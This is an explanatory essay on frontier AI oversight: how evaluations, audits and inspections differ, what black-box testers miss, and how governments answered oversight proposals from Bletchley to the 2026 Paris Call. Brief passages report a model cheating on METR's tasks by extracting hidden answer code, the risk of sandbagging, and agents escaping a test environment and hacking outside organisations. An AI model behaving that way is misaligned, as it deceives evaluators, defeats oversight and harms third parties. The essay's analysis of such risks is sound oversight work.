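# Why some governments resist independent oversight of AI

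## What an independent referee of AI would do and what it would need to see

An independent referee of artificial intelligence (AI) is a body that tests an AI system or checks whether its makers follow agreed rules. It is separate from both the company that built the system and that company's government. Most proposals for independent oversight concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. So far, the public has learned about these models and their risks mainly from the companies that make them.

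On 21 September 2026, a group of 22 political leaders, led by those of Finland and Norway, made three demands in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published by the President of Finland. First, companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Second, governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluation. Third, UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, the levels of ability that would trigger a response.

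In the Call, the word "mandatory" appears in a demand addressed to companies, with no mention of who would compel them, while states need only "explore". The Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Yet Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the future institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews, and the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. A government that objects to independent oversight could therefore be objecting to anything from voluntary tests to inspections by foreign officials.

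### Evaluation, audit, verification and assurance

People in this debate often use four words interchangeably, and one case shows how they differ. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, looked into how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

An evaluation tests a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran it on five tasks over ten business days. One task was a budget version of a contest in training a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. It did not set out to check whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in Anthropic's own policies.

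An audit checks a developer's practices and claims against a stated standard. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to one. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's report and other non-public data, and it agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

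Verification checks whether a company or a state keeps a commitment, by means that do not rest on its word. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. METR's work at Anthropic was something less, because METR relied on data and interviews that Anthropic provided. Had Anthropic promised another government never to train a model above a certain size, a referee would have needed evidence that the company had no chance to tidy up first. (Some authors use the word more loosely, for confirming any specific claim.)

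International assurance is evidence about one country's AI that other countries have reason to believe. Officials in another country can read the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Foreign officials therefore have to trust METR, an American organisation, which had to trust that Anthropic had shown it everything that mattered.

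### Four steps, from reading reports to entering data centres

Sovereignty is a state's claim to final authority within its territory, free of outside command. The proposals differ greatly in how much they would limit it.

A scientific panel demands little. The UN already has one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that the panel released its first thematic brief on the day of the Call. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, encouraged outside experts, including those at AI companies, to engage with it. A panel that reads published evidence needs no access to a model, and companies can decline to tell it more. If it reaches an alarming conclusion, it can only report it. But the published evidence has gaps. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier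 AI Auditing* that public information rarely covers the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

Joint testing by consent goes further, because an outsider works directly with the model. Nine governments and nine companies endorsed this approach on 9 November 2026 in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its signatories give existing networks of testing bodies a role in making methods and results comparable across countries, and they agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The developers among them commit to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but the qualifiers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate" leave them plenty of room to refuse.

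At this step, the evaluator sees only what the company offers. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could send prompts to the finished model and to a "railfree" version. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers, and it had OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. OpenAI could therefore refuse access before the test and publication after it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to an employee's, and has waived its right to block their publications, though it can still ask them to remove narrow categories of information. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three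 tiers still need permission to publish.

A bad finding can do some good even without legal force. Brundage and colleagues report that two national testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in pre-release testing that developers then fixed. But developers decide whether to fix what testers find. METR could report publicly that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, but it had no power to block a model's release.

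Compulsory outside evaluation takes that choice away from the company. The European Union has moved partway toward this. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, and a draft regulation of March 2026 specifies what the Commission could demand. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) lists model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that a provider gives its own staff. The Commission could also order a provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

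A provider that fails to meet its obligations risks fines. If there were a serious risk, the Commission could order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict rules, welcomes these provisions but still finds gaps. For example, the texts mention penalty payments without saying when or how the Commission may impose them. The Commission would also use these powers case by case. They don't require every model to pass an outside test before release, which is the natural reading of the Call's first demand.

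*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts. Between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce that risk. But fewer than 8% of them worked in industry, and the survey assumed that competent regulators would oversee the measures. The results are good evidence of what specialists believed in 2024, but they don't show whether such audits work.

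The most intrusive proposal is an inspectorate that can enter data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that relies on one. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (the arithmetic steps that the chips perform) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. A state could decline to join, but the members would respond to dangerous development with sanctions, visa bans and, if those failed, action to disrupt the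 project. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist and that verification could leak sensitive information.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder version, with inspections limited to the largest clusters of chips. It treats even those inspections as a distant goal, since the IAEA agreed on its own model text for inspections only thirteen years after its founding.

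Whether inspection is feasible today depends on how much it has to prove. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot run continuously. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale and put short-notice inspections in the top grade, which could satisfy a treaty partner who expects cheating. They guess that nobody could do such inspections properly before late 2027. The two judgements are compatible because inspectors can count chips this year, but showing that nobody has hidden a training run from them is much harder.

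### What an evaluator misses when it can only send prompts

An evaluator's access level is how much it may see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Outside evaluators mostly get black-box access.

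An evaluator can test only a fraction of the possible prompts, and the result depends on how skilfully they write them. A model may also behave dangerously only under a condition that test prompts rarely meet. If each test prompt independently has a chance ε of meeting that condition, then m prompts meet it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m. If one test prompt in a million meets the condition, an evaluator who sends 10,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour, even though the condition may be common in actual use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, builds on this to argue that no black-box test can reliably estimate the risk from such a model, even if the evaluator adapts each prompt to the previous answers. This is a worst-case argument and does not establish that any existing model behaves this way.

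A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned, in a passage that Uuk quotes, that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had too little information about the model to interpret the results fully. GPT-5.6 Sol posed the opposite problem, cheating on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its score therefore depended heavily on which cheating runs METR caught and how it counted them. METR could read the model's chain of thought, but an evaluator who saw only the final answers would have had more trouble telling ability from cheating.

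Deeper access helps with some of this. Further training can bring out abilities that a model does not show when asked, and attacks on its internals find weaknesses that prompts miss. Evaluators also need enough time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had half that for Opus 5.5, and Charnock and colleagues note that two evaluators of an earlier Claude model had less than a week. But deeper access also exposes more about the model. Word probabilities can reveal its size and design, and in the worst case fuller access could let someone reconstruct its weights.

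Even with complete access to one model, a referee learns nothing about models the company has not mentioned. Brundage and colleagues put a few weeks of prompt access, at a guessed cost of $300,000 to $600,000, in the lowest of their four grades and say it cannot detect undisclosed training runs or deliberate concealment. To detect those, a referee needs training records, accounts of how the company used its chips, interviews with staff, and eventually physical access to the company's buildings.

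### Independent of whom?

Everyone in this debate wants an independent referee, but they may mean different things by independence. One is independence from the company, which depends on who pays for the referee's work and who edits it. METR took no money for its work on Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and their upper grades require someone other than the audited company to pay. The EU draft covers an expert's industry ties over the previous 12 months. Uuk criticizes this as short compared with the three years that the European Medicines Agency applies to its experts.

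A referee can be independent of an AI company without being independent of that company's home government. CAISI is independent of OpenAI but is an office of the United States government. An American may be satisfied with that, but someone in Brasília or Beijing has no particular reason to be, because the state that vouches for the model also gains from its success. More rigorous audits would not solve this problem and may make it worse, since Brundage and colleagues expect the highest grade of audit to need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

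A referee would also need to be independent of rival governments, which matters most to the state being inspected. The European Commission is independent of American developers and the US government, but it is itself a public authority with its own interests. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted makes little attempt at neutrality. It puts the United States and China on the council that runs the agreement and supports each country's own efforts to monitor the other. This might convince both countries, since each would trust its own people, but it would also mean that inspectors in an American data centre could be working for the Chinese government.

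## How governments have answered the proposals since 2023

Governments have mostly answered proposals for outside checks on AI by signing a statement or leaving it unsigned. Neither choice is strong evidence of a government's view. The statements are not binding, so signing one commits a government to little, and a government that did not sign may object to the text, be waiting for its allies, or not have given it much thought. Few have given reasons. The meaning of a response also depends on the proposal, because the proposals range from a scientific panel to joint testing by consent, compulsory outside evaluation, and an inspectorate that can enter data centres.

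### Summit declarations from Bletchley to Delhi

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) recalled that the summit had strong American support and focused on the misuse of frontier AI and the loss of control over it. The United States, China, India and the European Union all signed the summit's declaration, agreeing to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, though each company would write its own.

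France hosted the next summit and changed its focus. Seven months before it opened, Pouget noted that the French government had given frontier AI risks a lower priority and preferred to talk about openness and innovation. He thought the government was doing this at least partly to oppose the US and UK approach of treating AI as a security matter.

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025) has six priorities, including wider access to AI, sustainability and more coordination in international governance. One mentions safe and trustworthy AI, but none concerns testing frontier models. The participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. So the statement does not take even the first step toward independent oversight of frontier AI.

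The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the AI summit communique. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China and India (Katz, 2025, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) also lists the European Union among the signatories.

The British gave three explanations for not signing the declaration that do not fit together well. The prime minister's spokesman told reporters only that the UK had been unable to agree to every part of it. According to Euro2day's *ΗΠΑ και Βρετανία δεν υπέγραψαν τη διακήρυξη για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, which relayed a Financial Times report, a government spokesperson complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national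 security. But someone close to the government called the wording too restrictive. A firmer and more specific proposal could have met the spokesperson's complaint, while the anonymous remark suggests that Britain wanted a looser text. On the official account, at least, Britain was not rejecting outside checks on AI.

The United States appears to have refused for different reasons. An official from a signatory country who attended the talks said the US disliked the language about a multilateral approach. Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit, but also said America wanted to work with other countries under international rules that encourage AI development. Both countries that refused had signed similar declarations at the earlier summits, as Euro2day pointed out, and the new one was no more binding.

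A year later, in February 2026, the US did sign a summit declaration in Delhi, which was also not binding. The American government therefore does not refuse every international statement about AI. Its responses to proposals that would give an outside body actual duties show what it does refuse.

### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution without a vote that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the panel's 40 members came up for approval in February 2026, the United States asked for its opposition to go on the record. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative said the panel overstepped the UN's mandate.

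This vote is probably better evidence of the American position than any missing signature. The United States objected that day to the UN having a role. A scientific panel, the lowest step on the scale, needs no access to any model, so a government worried only about secrets or about helping a rival would have had little reason to oppose it.

The large majority is less informative, because more than 70 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote and those in favour agreed to a panel that would require nothing of them. China and Russia both voted in favour, but their votes don't show whether either would let a foreign evaluator test a Chinese or Russian model.

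The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, in a session for all 193 UN member states. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system to govern AI at the session, according to Brookings (2026).

### Who signed the Call, and who did not

The Finnish and Norwegian leaders launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models after a summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives these incidents as background. The Call's first demand, mandatory testing before release, is on the third step of the scale. Its third demand, that UN members explore an institution that can "enable verification", could lead to the fourth.

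News reports gave different numbers of signatories. The President of the Republic of Finland published 22 names on 21 September 2026. Two of them are Finnish, the president and the prime minister, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries:

- from the European Union: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
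- from elsewhere in Europe: Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye
- from other regions: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, possibly by counting Finland twice. The Call remains open to other leaders.

Stanciuc also named the most notable absentees: the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India. Russia is not on the Finnish list either, so none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed the Call at its launch. Their absence matters for the third demand because only the Council can impose binding duties on every UN member, and each of the five can veto such a decision. States could still create an institution by treaty, but it would cover only those that joined.

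The United States was the only absentee to reject the idea in public that week. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reported the speech alongside the Canadian government's decision to sign. The other absences were not necessarily objections. France, for example, was not on the list in September, but in November President Emmanuel Macron mentioned the Call in his declaration as part of the groundwork for international cooperation.

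The signatories had their own reasons for signing. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that the risks of AI cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for work on safer AI by the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, which suggests that the government supports the project but would prefer that someone else lead it.

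On 23 September the Security Council held its own session on AI, with invited speakers including Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The setting was unusual because the Council has more legal power than any other UN body, and none of its permanent members had joined the Call two days earlier. The session's most visible effect so far has been on later texts. The declaration Macron's government issued in November listed the session, the Call and the Seoul commitments as a basis for further work.

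### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain did not sign the Call, but Stanciuc reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in the week of the launch that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is a group of the world's largest economies, including the US, China, India, Russia and the European Union. A G20 agreement would therefore cover the US and China, the two countries that lead in AI, which the Call does not. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member could block the agreement.

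It is still rather unclear what Britain would put to the G20. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 9 November, the British government spoke of advancing international standards and using AI to deal with major global problems. Standards are a more modest aim than a global agreement. They would help one country's testers understand another's results, but would not require anyone to be tested.

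A smaller arrangement with Canada gives some idea of what the British may have in mind. In October the two governments renewed a partnership that dates from 2024. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, it covers security standards that work in both countries, more information sharing (with sensitive material going through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance), and regular exchanges on evaluation methods. The two governments will also explore swapping staff and coordinating their evaluations. This joint testing is voluntary and the two countries already share intelligence, so it is unclear whether a similar arrangement could work in a group that includes Russia and China.

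### How France's G7 testing group failed

France tried something similar in 2026 as president of the G7, a group of advanced economies that also includes the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy and Canada. At a meeting of digital ministers in Paris on 29 May, the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, got the Americans to accept that AI safety needed discussing. Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* reported her saying that they had not accepted this at the beginning of the talks. The ministers agreed that AI models can pose certain risks and promised to deal with them in a way that favoured innovation.

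Two weeks later the American government took much stronger action by itself. On 12 June Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) quotes Macron as replying that it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but that the reaction was "strictly nationalist". Anthropic said that the government's concern about a possible security problem did not justify the step.

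The directive shaped the G7 summit that followed in Évian, France. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. OpenAI's Altman made the most ambitious proposal, telling the leaders that the world needed a forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of AI's abilities and risks. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations had told Fortune (2026) not to expect much, because the two leading AI powers left the other G7 economies little room for a "driving role".

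In September and October Le Hénanff held two further meetings with her G7 colleagues. She wanted them to commit to a high-level working group that would evaluate the safety of the most advanced models and exchange information about risks and incidents. This is the second step on the scale, joint testing by consent. The group would have involved only close allies, and nobody proposed giving it power over a model's release.

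The second meeting took place by video on 20 October and ended without a joint statement. France instead published a chair's statement, which a chair can issue without the approval of every member. On 4 November, Le Hénanff told a French Senate hearing that the initiative had failed. *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (To Pontiki, 2026) relays Politico's report of her remarks. She said that the United States was not willing for now to issue a statement with the other six and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She regretted this and said that France would carry on with other Europeans.

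The White House told it differently. An official, speaking anonymously, said that France had proposed a body with no clearly defined responsibilities, and that the administration feared needless bureaucracy. The official also pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely. ("Super intelligence" has been the administration's preferred term for AI since September.)

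These accounts agree on what happened but give different impressions of how final it was. Le Hénanff described the government as wanting to finish its own work first, while the official described it as seeing no need for the group and already having a domestic substitute.

The chair's statement gives some support to the official's claim that the proposal was vague. According to a detailed Japanese summary by 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, the high-level group was one option among several, and its purpose was to smooth coordination among four existing G7 channels, which deal with digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs. This bears little resemblance to the group that Le Hénanff described to the Senate, which would test models. For testing, the statement refers to existing bodies, such as the international network of national testing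 bodies, and to voluntary cooperation from developers and independent experts.

But the text's vagueness may be a result of American resistance as well as a cause of it. A chair who wants to keep a reluctant member in the negotiations tends to cut whatever that member dislikes. Without France's earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell whether the vagueness or the resistance came first.

It is also unclear how much the other five wanted the group. Le Hénanff's account implies that they were ready to sign something. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing. However, as 春夏冬 observed, Japan also benefits when the G7 builds on the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023. Since February 2025 the process has included a voluntary scheme for developers to report how they follow a code of conduct, and 31 organisations had responded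 to its latest version by October.

France plans to return to the talks in December, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*. It has little time, because the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will then set the agenda.

### Two declarations in November

Five days after the Senate hearing, Macron held a video meeting with about 50 participants. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, as well as the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The European Union had no official representative, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration.

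The counts of signatories differ here too. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and puts the number of companies at ten. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* adds Japan. The Dutch version has nine governments and nine companies. Nine national leaders, counting Macron, were at the meeting, so some lists may include governments that took part but did not sign. The declaration is open to new signatories, which could explain the other differences.

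Its signatories want "tangible and immediate results" in verification, among other things, but their promises concern the second step. Developers will accept some independent testing, warn others early about serious incidents, and have ways to shut their systems down. Libnanews found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that such voluntary promises had not worked before and would not work without regulators to follow up on them.

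The United States took part in the meeting but did not sign, and China did not sign either. Burnham offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, came about as close as any ally to stating a reservation when she stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

Within a week, on 15 November, the US announced its own declaration, an agreement with the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to protect AI supply chains. The partners will work together to prevent the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect ports, energy and computer networks, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The agreement does not include an independent oversight body. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates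 had also signed the Call, so they evidently saw no need to choose between the two. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. At the same time, Bessent said that the US and China would discuss ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

The table compares how six governments responded to the main proposals. "Not listed" means only that a government's name was missing, not that it objected.

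| Proposal | Date | Step on the scale | US | China | UK | EU | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 1: shared science | Signed | Signed | Host, signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Below 1 | Declined | Signed | Declined, gave reasons | Signed | Co-host, signed | Not listed |
| Members of the UN scientific panel | February 2026 | 1: scientific panel | Voted against | In favour | Did not oppose | Has no vote | Did not oppose | In favour |
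| The Call | September 2026 | 3, perhaps later 4 | Not listed; Trump rejected global control | Not listed | Not listed; has a G20 plan | Commission president signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| French G7 testing group | September–October 2026 | 2: joint testing | Declined, gave reasons | Not a member | No stated objection | No stated objection | Not a member | Not a member |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 2: joint testing | Attended, did not sign | Did not sign | Attended; not among the six in most reports | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

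### Does hosting a frontier developer decide a state's position?

Self-interest is a natural explanation for this record. The US and China are home to the leading developers, so outside checks would fall mainly on them, while the countries that ask for checks would bear little of the burden. Governments that depend on foreign models, and may lose them overnight, also have good reason to want a say in how those models are tested. After the American directive in June, the EU said that it needed technological sovereignty and Carney warned against relying on a few powerful American companies, as Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reported.

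The signatures on the Call are weak evidence for this explanation. Neither of the two main host countries signed, but most other countries did not sign either. If 20 of the other 191 UN members signed, or about 10%, there is roughly an 80% chance that two countries picked at random would both be non-signatories. India and Japan also did not sign, and neither has a developer that rivals the American ones.

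Hosting also fails to explain why China and the US respond differently to the least demanding proposals. China signed the Paris summit statement and voted for the members of the UN panel, and the US opposed both. Perhaps China supports such proposals because they require nothing of it, and would behave like the US if someone asked to test a Chinese model. No proposal has yet required China to allow such a test, so the record so far can't show whether it would.

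The change of government in the United States explains its shift in policy better than the location of the AI industry does. The US strongly supported the Bletchley summit in 2023, but in February 2025 a new administration declined to sign a weaker text. The leading developers were based in the US both times.

Countries with smaller developers show no clear pattern. Canada, whose government is investing $1.6 billion in the Canadian developer Cohere, signed both the Call and the Paris Call. France led the push for the testing group. Its main developer, Mistral, was reportedly seeking funds in June at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, although an American company owns it. Britain has signed neither the Call nor, by most accounts, the Paris Call, but it offers its own testing body to anyone who wants to cooperate.

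Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but the American government, Google and Meta did not. This further complicates the argument that the government is simply protecting its developers from outside testing, since some of them had publicly agreed to it. They may have agreed because the promises are voluntary, and they might well resist a compulsory version. Still, the American refusals since 2025 have mostly concerned proposals that would not have compelled any company to do anything, so the burden on developers cannot be the whole explanation.

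## The objection that no outside body has authority over a nation's AI

American officials' most common objection is that nobody outside the United States has the right to govern American AI. This objection would apply even to an international body that was fair, fast and discreet.

### What American officials have said

In a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the United Nations transcript, he wanted progress to rest on free citizens, cooperating statesmen and the "independence and sovereignty of nations". He still accepted some rules, saying that AI for national security would meet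 the standards of American law. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took his main message to be that the UN would not dictate AI policy to the United States.

Kratsios was blunter in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that governance should serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He told other governments that they could put their own people first without joining international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

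The UN encourages every country to have some computing power, data and models of its own. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, called this a waste of money in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, which he defined as "the power not to copy what exists, but to create what does not". His essay does not discuss inspection or testing. Two days later Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State, linked sovereignty to global governance at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as wanting to dispel "the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China proposed.

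Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, but he made little legal argument. According to excerpts in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he said the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice, and that other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to do that". Like Kratsios, he assumed that someone may need to control AI and that Americans should do it.

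This hostility to international authority is older than the debate about AI. Trump told the General Assembly in 2018 that he rejected globalism, as Proto Thema's *Donald Trump* reported. But he does not reject all international verification. In his speech to the Assembly in September 2025, a day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, he proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons. "Hopefully the UN can play a constructive role," he said, according to the dwkcommentaries blog post *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*. The United States is a party to that treaty, so the system would presumably cover American laboratories too.

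### The argument, step by step

None of these speeches sets out the whole argument. The part about legal authority can be put like this:

1. A state has final authority over what people and companies do within its territory.
2. An outside body can share in that authority only if the state agrees.
3. The United States has not agreed to let any outside body govern AI.
4. Therefore no outside body has authority over AI in the United States.

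As a statement of the law, this is close to correct. General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind anyone, and the United States has a veto in the Security Council. But the conclusion settles little, because the governments behind the Call and the Paris Call were asking other states to agree to something. To show that the United States should refuse, the argument needs two more premises, and Kratsios's speech in New Delhi suggests both:

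5. The people who live under rules for AI should be able to replace those who make them.
6. An international body either has power over national decisions, and then those people cannot replace its officials, or has no such power, and then it is merely symbolic.
7. Therefore the United States should not agree to one.

This is a serious argument, even for people who do not share the administration's politics. If a federal agency wrongly kept a useful medical model off the market, American voters could punish the president who appointed its head, but they would have no comparable way to punish an international official in Geneva or Vienna.

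Premise 6 is the weak point because it leaves out a body that gathers and publishes evidence but decides nothing. Such a body is more than symbolic, since people can act on its findings, and it does not take any decision away from a government.

In both speeches, Kratsios also warned that bureaucracy and excessive regulation hold back innovation. This is separate from his claim about authority. A federal agency in Washington that took two years to approve each model would slow innovation badly without reducing American sovereignty. An international body that could veto any model but always decided within a day would reduce sovereignty without slowing innovation much. Evidence about costs and delays therefore bears only on the claim about bureaucracy.

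Helberg's definition of sovereignty blurs the objection about authority with the one about bureaucracy. If a country is sovereign because it can invent new things, then foreign officials could give it binding orders without reducing its sovereignty, provided that they did not slow its inventors down. A domestic regulator that did slow them down would reduce it. The definition therefore leaves only the objection about bureaucracy.

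Helberg's example also shows that he tolerates some reliance on outsiders. He praises American companies' choice to buy 5G network equipment from trusted allies when the United States had no major maker of its own. A supporter of the authority objection could answer that a buyer can change suppliers, whereas a country under an international regulator cannot change regulators.

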